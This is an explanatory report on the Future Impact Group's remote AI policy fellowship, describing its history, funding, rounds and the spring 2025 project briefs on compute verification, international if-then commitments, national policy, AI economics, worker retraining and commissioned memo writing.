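# The Future Impact Group's AI policy fellowship: projects, project leads and results

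## What is the Future Impact Group's AI policy fellowship, and how does it work?

The Future Impact Group (FIG), which dates from 2023, runs a part-time, remote research fellowship on artificial intelligence (AI). Fellows spend about twelve weeks on a research project under an outside expert, typically from a university, a think tank or an AI company. Fellows on the AI policy track study how governments and companies should respond to AI. FIG also runs a philosophy track on the ethics and foundations of AI safety, and has more recently listed AI sentience (whether AI systems can have experiences) as a separate area.

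FIG uses "fellows" and "research associates" interchangeably for the people it accepts. A project lead is the expert who proposes a project and supervises the fellows on it. Before a round opens, each lead describes the work in a project brief, which normally also covers the kind of candidate they want and the result they expect.

### Origins, staff and money

Suryansh Mehta, FIG's co-founder and president, researched cost-effective giving in global health and development before switching to AI around the time ChatGPT appeared. He then spent a couple of years working on a textbook about AI risks. According to Mehta's profile on The Org, a staff-directory site, FIG began in August 2023 as the Oxford Future Impact Group, with five academic research groups. Luke Dawes, the managing director, previously taught AI governance to officials and other professionals at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI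 safety courses. He had also supported research at the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, and served as an Australian diplomat in Tehran.

In *Our Vision for FIG*, Mehta and Dawes argue for part-time, remote work because most chances to work on the problems they consider most pressing are full-time, in-person jobs in a handful of cities, which many talented would-be researchers cannot or do not take. They don't estimate how many people this excludes, but the growth of a similar programme makes the claim believable. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), also part-time and remote, offered more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round, as its organisers announced in *SPAR Spring 2026*.

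FIG started with a wide range of causes. Mehta and Dawes mention global health and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences of their own. They then dropped global health and narrowed the list to two areas, AI policy and "Philosophy for Safe AI", which they thought could have an outsized effect on the long-term future. The philosophy area remained broad, covering suffering risks and ideological fanaticism in autumn 2024 and a full set of AI sentience projects in spring 2025. By the round that closed in October 2025, AI sentience had become a third area, according to andpurpose.world, a site that lists grants and fellowships.

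The one outside funder on record is Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. It recommended $219,133 to the Oxford Future Impact Group for its research mentorship programme, according to an undated entry from the foundation Good Ventures. The grant is listed under building capacity in work on global catastrophic risks, which suggests that it was mainly meant to bring people into the field. It is unclear how many rounds the money covered.

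### One round, from brief to first day

In spring 2025, the best-documented round, Future Impact Group first published fifteen policy project briefs from fourteen leads under four headings: economics and society, national and international policy, writing and journalism, and miscellaneous. Candidates then applied with particular projects in mind, so the choice of topic and supervisor came at the start.

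The briefs mattered more than FIG's general call for applicants. The call used the same wording for both tracks, including a request for specialists in decision theory and game theory, so it would have been little help to a policy applicant. Requirements varied widely between project leads. One set no hard requirements. Another hoped for significant experience of the US executive branch, but urged people who were unsure to apply anyway. Several wanted postgraduates but would take advanced undergraduates.

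Applications opened on 13 February and closed at the end of Saturday 8 March, a window of 23 days. Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship* has the rest of the calendar:

- FIG assessed applications as they came in, encouraged people to apply early, and invited anyone who needed an extension to ask.
- In late March, FIG and the project lead were to interview the candidates they had picked out.
- In April, successful candidates would hear the decision, join FIG's online platform, meet their team and start work.

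Some leads' timetables fitted this calendar badly. Rob Trager and Nick Caputo of the Oxford Martin School, a research school at Oxford University, expected one of their projects to begin at the end of February, before applications had closed. Trager's research agenda on risk management was due for publication in April, when fellows were supposed to arrive. An early applicant might have joined in time to shape that paper, but someone who applied on 8 March probably could not have.

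Once a project starts, its lead directs the research and FIG provides most of the support, including coworking sessions, help when a project runs into trouble, and career guidance. The programme also includes opening and closing events, guest speakers, networking and research sprints (short periods of concentrated work). FIG describes the programme as "remote-first", which allows for some in-person meetings, and it held a research residency in spring 2024 where Mehta presented his own work.

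This support probably matters more than it would in an office, because fellows can have little contact with their project lead. Markus Anderljung, director of policy and research at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, offered mainly written feedback about once a fortnight, or about six rounds over twelve weeks, with meetings when useful. Seven of the fifteen policy briefs called for people who could work with little supervision, so a newcomer who needed close teaching would have had to choose a project carefully.

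FIG doesn't state a cohort size or an acceptance rate in its description of the fellowship, its spring 2025 briefs or its autumn 2024 announcement. The number of briefs is a poor guide to cohort size, since some leads wanted one person and others several. Other programmes give only a rough idea of how selective FIG might be. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide for newcomers, gives odds of acceptance of about 20% for SPAR's autumn 2025 round, for people who applied to three to five projects, and about 5% for the summer 2026 round of MATS, a full-time programme. Both figures are for technical research, and the rate for FIG's policy track could be well outside that range.

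### Known rounds

The details of the first two rounds in the table below come from FIG's own material. The source for autumn 2024 is FIG's call for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Future Impact Group's Fellowship is now accepting applications!*, which was open to everyone from students to mid-career professionals. The later rows have weaker sources. An AI wrote the text of both *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship* and *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, two entries on an opportunities board for people in the effective altruism movement. The andpurpose.world entry gives the same deadline, hours and length as the first of these. The Bengio round has no second source here, so its details deserve more caution.

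| Round | Application deadline | Hours a week | Areas on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 28 September 2024 | 5–10 | AI policy; philosophy |
| Spring 2025 | 8 March 2025 | 5–10 | AI policy; philosophy for safe AI, including AI sentience |
| Winter 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 8 or more | AI policy; philosophy for safe AI; AI sentience |
| Early 2026, with Yoshua Bengio | 13 February 2026 | About 10 or more | Three AI policy projects |

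The fellowship usually has many leads, each with their own project, but the 2026 round was led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, with senior staff at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. Fellows were to write policy reports with him on insurance and liability, concentration of power, or military AI. The fellowship advertised for people from fields such as insurance, economics and defence policy, and described a strong AI background as helpful but optional.

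If the listings are right, the minimum commitment rose from five hours a week in autumn 2024 to about ten in early 2026. FIG has not explained the change. The simplest explanation is that five hours was too little time for the kind of report that project leads wanted, but the Bengio round may just have been unusually demanding.

FIG remained active later in 2026, at least on the sentience side. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on digital minds, which closed on 24 July 2026, gave FIG a role in reviewing applications for career development fellowships and arranging networking for the fellows. Longview, which advises large donors, has close ties to FIG, and Mehta was working for both in spring 2025. This does not show whether the policy track took on new fellows after the Bengio round.

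### What the hours allow

FIG fellows work five to ten hours a week for twelve weeks, or 60 to 120 hours in total. That is equivalent to one and a half to three weeks of full-time work. A full-time programme of the same length allows about 480 hours.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was one of the spring 2025 leads, estimated that a single article of 1,000 to 2,000 words would take at least 20 hours. At that rate, a fellow could write at most three to six articles during the whole fellowship. Other leads hoped for a full paper within the twelve weeks, which looks ambitious for one person working alone but less so for a team. Three fellows working ten hours a week each would have 360 hours between them, although they would spend some of that time keeping one another informed.

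The fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is a good comparison because it also lasts twelve weeks. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000 to work full-time from 22 February to 14 May 2027, with another $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. Everyone spends the first two weeks in Washington. Those two weeks total 80 hours, compared with 60 hours for an entire FIG fellowship at five hours a week. During the remaining ten weeks, fellows meet weekly with a mentor and an IAPS manager.

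The two programmes also select fellows and projects in a different order. IAPS first chooses its fellows, through a written task and two interviews, one of them pre-recorded, and then matches them with mentors and projects. Fellows on its research track work out a question with a supervisor during the first weeks. At FIG, the question has usually been chosen before the fellow arrives, which saves valuable time when a fellow has only 60 hours. According to Trager's brief on risk management, for example, an outline already existed, so fellows could begin on new sections at once. FIG fellows have less say over the question as a result, although Anderljung did invite fellows to design their own projects.

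Funding explains much of the difference in scale. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows, and stipends for that many would cost at least $810,000 before travel. The whole Open Philanthropy grant to FIG would cover about twelve of those stipends. FIG mentions no standard stipend in its description of the fellowship, and most of the spring 2025 policy briefs offered no pay, though a few leads had money for their own projects. The website andpurpose.world labels the winter 2025 round "Funded" but gives no amount. Unpaid part-time work is common at this level. For instance, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce asked for eight unpaid hours a week for twelve weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort*.

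The format therefore suits people who already have an income or a degree to finish, such as a doctoral student, or a civil servant or lawyer who wants to try AI policy before giving up a job. It also suits people far from Washington and London. IAPS accepts remote fellows, but they must arrange their own visas for the two weeks in Washington, and it keeps part-time places for a few exceptional candidates. The IAPS terms are clearly better for someone who needs a wage and could leave a job for three months. FIG's format also benefits project leads, who get research help and share the work of selecting fellows with FIG.

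Part-time fellows give up depth. In 100 hours they can complete a literature review, a policy memo or one section of a larger paper, but usually not a study that needs new data, long interviews or several rounds of outside review, unless they stay on after the twelve weeks, as some project leads hoped they would. Full-time fellows also run short of time. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by four to twelve weeks.

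## What have fellows been asked to research on regulation, compute and international agreements?

Eight of the fifteen policy briefs that the Future Impact Group published for spring 2025 dealt with regulation, relations between states, company safety practice or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction). The project leads wanted very different things, ranging from a jointly written paper to assistance with running a conference.

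| Project | Leads | Result the leads wanted | How fellows would work with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| International if-then commitments | Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, Safe AI Forum | Blog post in the first month, full paper by week 12 | Joint authorship in a small team |
| Advanced AI and international security | Rob Trager, Oxford Martin School | Two events, with summaries | Support for the organisers |
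| Playbook for the US executive branch | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Part of a report due in three to six months | Work on one or more subquestions |
| Independent governance research | Markus Anderljung, GovAI | Fellow's choice | Written comments about once a fortnight |
| Late AI releases in the UK and EU | Markus Anderljung, GovAI | Fellow's choice | Fellow leads, with little oversight |
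| Research agenda for AI risk management | Rob Trager, Oxford Martin School | New sections of a paper | Additions to an existing outline |
| Governance of open-source AI | Rob Trager and Nick Caputo, Oxford Martin School | Briefing memos, one or two meetings, summaries | Day-to-day work with Caputo |
| Lessons from algorithmic trading | Lewis Hammond, Cooperative AI Foundation | Short report, as the basis for a paper, blog post or briefing | General guidance and introductions to experts |

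Descriptions of the other rounds are much less detailed. FIG's autumn 2024 call lists subjects and institutions but no individual projects. For winter 2025, andpurpose.world lists only broad policy themes, such as governance and the economy. The three topics in Yoshua Bengio's early 2026 round are known only in outline.

### Compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Datasets and algorithms are hard to control because anyone who gets hold of one can copy it almost for free. A chip is a physical object, and while one company is using the chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

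*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its chips. Three of its nineteen authors, Anderljung, Trager and Bengio, have led FIG projects. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of specialised chips, in data centres so large, and using so much power, that outsiders can find them. Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Governments can count chips and measure their performance. A government that wanted to restrict the supply would have only a few firms to deal with, because TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces.

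Chips give much less control over a model that already exists. Running a single copy takes far less compute than training did, so stolen or published models can spread to unmonitored computers. Sastry and colleagues also accept that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes between checks on where exported chips are, who is using them and what they are being used for. An agreement about dangerous AI depends heavily on checking use, because even a complete register of chips would not show what their owners do with them.

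*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a check might work. A developer first declares what it has used its chips for. Inspectors then confirm that the declared models came from the declared training and pass any required tests. They also have to rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

Power meters could help at known sites. If a data centre uses far more electricity than its declared work should need, the declaration is probably incomplete. Inspectors could also intercept data passing between chips, or use security features inside the chips to record what the chips ran. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around these technical methods until substantial further research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but their success would depend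 on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were.

Hidden sites may be harder still. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that finding them is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Ownership records also have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

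The Future Impact Group (FIG) was most clearly involved in this subject in autumn 2024, when it advertised technical governance work on compute verification and on evaluations, which test what a model can do. The leads were staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and former OpenAI contractors. FIG didn't name the leads or specify the fellows' tasks or outputs in its call, but it did mention confidential memos that earlier participants had written for meetings with cloud computing companies.

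The two subjects complement each other. To enforce a rule against dangerous capabilities, inspectors need to evaluate what a model can do and confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer trained and runs.

No spring 2025 brief was about compute itself. The closest came from a lead listed as "Mauricio B", who wanted a team to review research on how science makes progress and draw lessons for funders of AI safety and governance, including verification. Many of the engineering problems in verification are still unsolved, so it was sensible to ask how to fund the research.

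### Promises between states

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if AI reaches a stated capability or level of risk. AI companies make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for handling more dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the commitments remain a key part of such frameworks.

The worked example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The "if" condition is met by a model whose advice could give this person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

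Under the "then", the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

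Nobody can safely run the real experiment, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably well short of the threshold. A good score is more ambiguous, and a cautious developer would act on it early to leave a margin for error.

Siddiqui and Duan wanted to know whether governments could make promises like this to one another. Their organisation, the Safe AI Forum, hosts the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together experts from around the world. The forum began inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* recommends a related idea, early-warning thresholds for model capabilities, to build on companies' voluntary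 commitments.

Fellows on the project were to judge whether conditional promises could work between states, set out what a good one would need, and draft sample promises for particular dangers. The brief's examples of dangers include AI agents that speed up AI research to a risky degree and open-source systems that help rogue groups build weapons of mass destruction. The project leads, Siddiqui and Duan, would be co-authors, but they expected fellows to work with one or two other researchers and to need little supervision.

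A treaty proposal from March 2025, just before the fellows were due to start, shows what a state-level version could look like. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) criticises many existing initiatives for relying on voluntary commitments or broad principles. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises the proposed treaty, which would require strict oversight of development above a set amount of compute. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty's trigger is an amount of compute, whereas the Carnegie example uses a capability. Compute is easier for outsiders to measure, but it is a cruder guide to danger, particularly as training methods improve.

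Promises between states are harder to check than a company's promises about its own models. A company can test its own models, report the results to its board and let outside auditors in, and a government can later turn the promise into law. States have no regulator above them. Foreign inspectors might steal a model, its training data or its code, and a government trying to hide a project can use its intelligence services.

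Cheating also does more damage between states than between companies. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could put itself at a strategic disadvantage by holding back alone, and for some dangers this would barely reduce the risk. Companies face a milder version of the same problem, so the Carnegie Endowment paper suggests letting a company drop its commitment if a rival outside the rules is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause could wreck an agreement between states, because each government would be acting on guesses about the other's secret work.

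It is also hard to agree on whether the "if" condition has been met. A model that looks harmless in testing may be much more capable with different prompts, further training or extra tools. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether it had met the condition, and a government that wanted to carry on could deliberately test it badly.

The project could still be useful despite these serious obstacles. Baker and colleagues cite the history of arms control as evidence that rivals will cooperate against an extreme shared danger. They also suggest that states could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make verification a central part of their proposed agreement led by the United States and China because the two sides don't trust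 each other. The conditional form may also help, since governments could sign without first agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive.

Trager's project on international security focused more on building a field. Trager, whom GovAI's *Team* page lists as its international governance lead, planned one online and one in-person event to teach security studies scholars about the risks of advanced AI and find questions they could work on together. Fellows would research the background, map possible scenarios, help with logistics and write up the discussions. The project was the better choice for a fellow who wanted to meet people in the field, but its brief doesn't ask for a paper, so anyone who wanted a publication would have been better off with Siddiqui and Duan.

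FIG had also offered work on international governance in autumn 2024, led by IDAIS staff and senior GovAI researchers. Security remained a topic in 2026, with Bengio's project on military AI.

### National policy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked fellows to research how the US executive branch should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He was already working on a playbook and wanted fellows to take on parts of it. One fellow might study which forms of international coordination were most likely and how the US government should prepare for them. Another might study how the executive branch could steer AI companies, for instance through government contracts.

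Contracts are attractive because an administration can often attach conditions to what it buys without waiting for Congress. But the conditions affect only companies that want the government's business, and a later administration could drop them. Knowing how federal agencies work would matter a great deal here, so Lifland hoped for applicants with experience of executive powers, the national security establishment or diplomacy with China. Technical knowledge of AI was helpful but optional.

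Markus Anderljung's better-defined proposed project was about AI products that reach the UK and the EU late or never. Such delays had been reported over the previous year. A fellow would compare UK and EU release dates with those in the United States, work out what caused the delays and recommend what regulators could do about them.

Launch dates are easier to establish than the reasons for a delay. A company might hold a product back because the law is unclear or an approval is slow. It might also try to put pressure on lawmakers by holding a product back or by blaming regulation for an ordinary business decision. Anderljung's brief asked for someone able to weigh explanations "from legal and bureaucratic hurdles to strategic lobbying". Including the UK was useful because it is outside the EU, so an EU-only law can't by itself explain a delay in both places unless the company plans launches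 for Europe as a single market.

Anderljung also let fellows design their own projects, and they could start from a list of open questions in AI governance. Only one question, on the business strategy behind releasing model weights, was off limits. Applicants had to write what was in effect a small research proposal, describing what they would produce and how, preferably in detail. This would have suited someone who already knew the field. Anderljung's occasional comments could correct a project's direction, but could hardly make up for a poor initial question.

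None of the fifteen spring 2025 briefs was about a particular bill. The closest were Lifland's, which focused on what the executive could do, and Anderljung's on release delays, which dealt with the effects of regulation in general. This may be because a bill can change or fail within weeks, and a part-time fellow would have struggled to keep up.

FIG's earlier work on regulation was also general. In an undated call for applicants, the Oxford Group on AI Policy, which Mehta organised, offered students short research projects on questions such as which standards or regulations might reduce harms from AI.

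### Company practice and AI agents

Companies' frontier safety frameworks differ in what they cover and how firmly they commit the company. Trager's research agenda was a step towards a "gold standard" for managing AI risk. It would survey existing practice, identify unsolved problems and suggest projects for different groups. Fellows would review the literature, ask experts which questions remained open and draw clear diagrams of a complicated field. Trager wanted people with first-hand experience of technology standards or risk management, which is more common in industry than among students of AI policy. The outline was already written, so this project probably offered fellows the quickest way to make a visible contribution.

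Bengio's 2026 project considered insurance and liability as other ways to influence company behaviour. Safety frameworks rely on a company's own rules, while liability makes the company pay for harm it causes, and insurers have a reason to charge careless companies more.

Open-source AI complicates both approaches. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore considers a rule against publishing any model that crosses the weapons threshold. It also stresses that open models have large benefits, and that some risks might justify tighter security for private models without justifying a ban on open ones.

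Trager and Caputo planned meetings on how to govern such models, first online and then in person, with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as their partner. Fellows would review the research, write memos to prepare participants, summarise the discussions and coordinate any follow-up. The meetings were likely to become regular if the first ones went well. Writing a fair briefing for people who disagree is good training for policy work, but an outsider would find it hard to see afterwards what the fellow had contributed.

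For his project, Lewis Hammond wanted fellows to study the safeguards that financial markets use for trading algorithms and work out which lessons carry over to more advanced AI agents. Trading algorithms already react to one another at high speed, with a lot of money at stake. They can collude, or set off a flash crash, in which prices collapse within minutes. Regulators and exchanges have developed ways to prevent this, such as circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall.

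The comparison is good up to a point. An exchange can monitor every order placed on it and halt all trading, but AI agents that book travel, write software and negotiate with one another have no single marketplace where a regulator could do the same. They may also be able to do things that a trading algorithm can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses agents that can bind themselves to a course of action, which could help them cooperate but could also make extortion more effective and leave no way to back down in a crisis.

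Hammond admitted not being an expert in finance, law or economics, and required fellows to have a background in at least one of them. Hammond would share knowledge of AI governance and introduce fellows to specialists in both fields. The fellow would therefore know more than Hammond about finance, and would have to notice without much help when a rule made for stock exchanges didn't fit AI agents.

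## What economic research and commissioned writing has the track offered?

The remaining seven briefs from spring 2025 covered economics, research funding and writing. Four were research projects, and one was to write magazine-style articles. In the other two, fellows would write short memos for a client, either Google DeepMind or Longview Philanthropy.

### Measuring an economy that partly serves AI

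Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, wanted fellows to help measure economic growth from the point of view of AI as well as people. National accounts, which produce figures such as gross domestic product (GDP), treat people as the ones the economy is for. Korinek observed that a growing share of economic activity goes into building, running and improving AI. The planned result was a blog post comparing a set of indicators for the AI economy with the usual measures of growth.

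A made-up economy shows the problem. In its first year it produces $100 of goods and services, of which people consume $95 and AI systems use $5 in the form of chips, electricity and engineers' time. A year later, at the same prices, people consume $97 and AI systems use $10. Total output has grown by 7% and the part that serves AI by 100%, but an economist who looked only at human consumption would see ordinary growth of about 2%.

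GDP does better than that because it includes investment, such as new data centres. But it doesn't show many of the AI services that businesses buy. If an insurer pays for an AI model to process claims, statisticians treat the payment as a cost of producing insurance and count only the insurance, to avoid counting the same value twice.

Prices add a second problem. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, argued that what people buy takes more human labour to produce than what machines need, so the price of machine inputs falls faster. Suppose spending on each rises by 5%. If the prices people pay rise by 3%, they get about 2% more. If the prices of chips and other machine inputs fall by 30%, the spending on them buys 50% more.

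Korinek's underlying model treats humans and machines alike, as "entities" that use up output to maintain, improve or multiply themselves:

Xₕ + Xₘ = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

The left side is what humans and machines absorb. The right side is what the economy can produce from human labour (Lₕ) and machine labour (Lₘ), each multiplied by its productivity (Aₕ and Aₘ), and a resource in fixed supply (T), such as land. While machines are unproductive, they compete with people for resources. More productive machines can support a larger human population, but the fixed supply of T creates a danger. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains Korinek's worry that very intelligent machines or enhanced humans could take so much of what is scarce that ordinary people fall below subsistence.

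In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) later turned the idea into a measure by imagining all data centres and AI laboratories on an island. The island sells AI services to the human economy and trains models for its own future use. Its GDP is the value of those services and that training, minus the electricity and labour it imports. On this measure, American "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in 2025, up 145% in money terms and roughly 2,600% after adjusting for falling prices and better models.

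The second, very large figure relies on benchmark scores to measure how much the models have improved, and Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between scores and economic value is uncertain. Economists once suspected that GDP was missing much of the value of the internet, but those who checked found the error too small to explain slow productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey agree with that finding but think AI could be different because it may replace workers, whereas earlier technology still needed people to use it. The case for new statistics therefore depends largely on AI's future effects.

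### Jobs, retraining and policies for after AGI

Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind offered a project on how AI will affect work and workers. It would use experiments and existing data, and focus particularly on retraining programmes and the social and psychological value of having a job. Jacobs asked for a strong data science background and advanced skills in R, a programming language for statistics, but didn't specify an output. According to the brief, funding was possible but not guaranteed.

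The statistical skills matter because retraining is hard to evaluate. As Jacobs (2025) explains in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, people who sign up may be more motivated than people who don't, so a good result may have little to do with the course. Researchers can compare each trainee with a similar person who had no training, but they can't match people on traits that nobody recorded. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and the American ones have had discouraging results. In a trial that ran from 1987 to 1992, training did not significantly improve employment or earnings. In a later one, intensive one-to-one counselling helped people, but training had no measurable effect on their jobs or pay within 30 months.

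*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) uses government records of 23 million periods of participation in the main US public programme for jobseekers. Where the data allowed, Jacobs and Canedy scored the change in a person's situation from −1 to 1. Half of the score came from wages and half from whether the new job involved less of the routine work that ordinary software automates most easily. The median score was 0.01, almost no change, and 45% of participants went back to their old industry. Apprenticeships had the best results, though only about 5% of participants received retraining of any kind.

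Even these results probably overstate the programme's benefits, since the score leaves out people who had no job afterwards. The score is also a poor measure of exposure to AI, because someone who moves from routine clerical work into analysis gets a better score but may be more exposed to current AI models than before.

Other researchers are more hopeful about retraining. Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) reports that a team including Karen Ni of the Harvard Kennedy School found benefits for displaced workers even in occupations at risk of automation. The two findings may be compatible, because a programme can help people recover their wages without moving them into safer work.

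Deric Cheng, then at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, planned a collection of papers on what economic policies governments should adopt in a world with AGI. Each fellow would spend about twelve weeks writing and publishing a paper that assessed one concrete policy. Cheng expected the collection to become "the seminal work" on the subject. He was looking for master's and doctoral students and mid-career professionals who could work largely on their own and preferably knew some econometrics.

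Cheng slightly overstated the gap in calling this kind of research "virtually non-existent". Korinek's 2018 slides had already listed guaranteed subsistence incomes, property rights reserved for humans and efforts to steer technology as possible responses, but didn't assess any of them in detail, so fellows had plenty left to do.

*Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, which announced a series of essays from a group Cheng leads, gives an idea of the available topics, including international taxation, liability for AI and alternatives to a universal basic income. A fellow who chose taxation would have needed the sort of figures Korinek was after. Korinek and McKelvey point out that official statistics can't show how much a given tax on AI would raise, because nobody has properly measured what the government would tax.

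Cheng's project may also have been part of an effort that extended beyond FIG. In a short online profile, *Deric Cheng*, he mentions guiding thirty fellows in economic policy research at Convergence Analysis, but doesn't say how many came through FIG.

FIG offered economic work in other rounds too. Its autumn 2024 call, *Future Impact Group's Fellowship is now accepting applications!*, mentions projects on labour markets and on AI's effects on society, and the economy remained a theme in winter 2025.

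### How to pay for safety research

Metascience is the study of how research makes progress. Mauricio B, a technology and security policy fellow at a Washington think tank, thought that people working on AI safety and governance had barely used it. The fellows' review would lead to a blog post for policymakers and private donors, and perhaps a presentation to researchers. The project had no hard requirements, which made it the most open of the seven.

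The brief names three ways to fund research, which differ mainly in who picks the approach and who loses money if it fails:

- With an ordinary grant, such as those from the US National Science Foundation, researchers propose a project, reviewers judge it and the funder pays whether or not it works.
- An ARPA, or advanced research projects agency, gives a programme manager a technical goal and a budget. The manager can back several teams at once and drop the ones that fall behind.
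- Under an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a set standard. Developers carry the cost of failure.

Mauricio B didn't name a favourite, and the best choice probably depends on the problem. An advance market commitment could suit a tamper-resistant device for checking what AI chips are doing, since a funder can describe the tests it must pass and governments might want thousands of these devices. It would work badly for aligning AI with human intentions, because nobody can yet write a test to show whether a developer has succeeded. Grants suit such open-ended work better. An ARPA-style programme makes most sense when the goal is clear but several routes to it look plausible.

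### Writing for a client

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wanted several fellows to write memos of two to four pages answering specific questions. Memos would normally be due two to seven days after a request, and Krier hoped they would need few edits. Possible topics included one country's rules on government purchases of AI, trends in the benchmarks that evaluation firms use, and how markets had reacted to new models. Google DeepMind would pay, but the brief doesn't give a rate. Fellows needed the right to work where they lived and had to be available for urgent requests during British office hours.

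Krier expected fellows working five to ten hours a week to write about two memos a week, or about 24 over twelve weeks. That leaves two and a half to five hours for each memo, including the reading, which is enough to summarise existing research but rarely to add to it.

FIG's co-founder, Suryansh Mehta, offered similar work at Longview Philanthropy. Fellows would turn grantmakers' analyses into one- or two-page summaries for wealthy donors, write updates on AI policy, and help write or edit reports on organisations Longview funds. The pay was £30 to £50 an hour, or £1,800 to £6,000 for five to ten hours a week over twelve weeks, but this total wasn't guaranteed because Longview would pay for projects as they came up. The work could continue indefinitely and might lead to a full-time job.

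Dan Hendrycks's articles for the Center for AI Safety were closer to journalism. The centre was setting up a new platform for them and offered writers access to its network of experts. Hendrycks wanted at least one article a month and ideally one a fortnight, a pace that would take up at least a fellow's full ten hours a week. The brief doesn't mention pay.

| Project | Who sets the question | Pay | Intended readers | Can the fellow show the work? |
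|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek: measuring growth | Korinek | None mentioned | The public | Yes, as a blog post |
| Jacobs: jobs and retraining | Jacobs | Possible | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cheng: policies after AGI | Cheng sets the theme | None mentioned | Governments and the public | Yes, as a paper |
| Mauricio B: metascience | Mauricio B | None mentioned | Policymakers and funders | Yes, as a blog post |
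| Krier: policy memos | Krier | Yes, from Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Not stated |
| Mehta: donor memos | Longview Philanthropy | £30–50 an hour | Donors and grantmakers | No, but it can go on a CV |
| Hendrycks: articles | Not stated | None mentioned | The public | Yes, once published |

FIG had done some private work before, such as the memos for meetings with cloud computing companies. Other programmes encourage similar writing. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists a past fellow's series of memos to inform live policy development as an example project.

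Krier's fellows would be answering questions that someone at a leading AI company had just asked, whereas a fellow can spend twelve weeks on a careful paper that no official or executive ever reads. They would also get frequent practice at writing briefly and to a deadline, which is a large part of most policy jobs. Pay also opens the fellowship to people who can't afford to spend their evenings on unpaid work.

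The client decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, a drawback that none of the briefs discusses. One of Krier's suggested topics was a comparison of Responsible Scaling Policies, a kind of frontier safety framework. If a fellow concluded that Google DeepMind's own rules were weaker than a competitor's, the company could keep the memo private and quote only the flattering parts. The risk is smaller for a factual question, such as what a country's procurement rules require, because the company gains nothing from a wrong answer.

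The concern is greater for Mehta's memos, because the fellow's brief was to write persuasively. The grantmakers would already have done the analysis, and the fellow's job was to present it well to potential donors. Longview has legitimate reasons to keep such memos private, since they may contain frank judgements about small organisations or details a grantee shared in confidence. But outside experts then can't point out a mistake before a donor acts on it.

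Open research has company ties too. Jacobs works for Google DeepMind, and Korinek now also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of another leading AI company. But readers of a published paper can take those ties into account and examine the reasoning. For example, Korinek and McKelvey had little data on how AI companies divide their computing power between training models and running them, so they assumed an equal split and said so. Readers who doubt that assumption can try a different split and see how much the results change.

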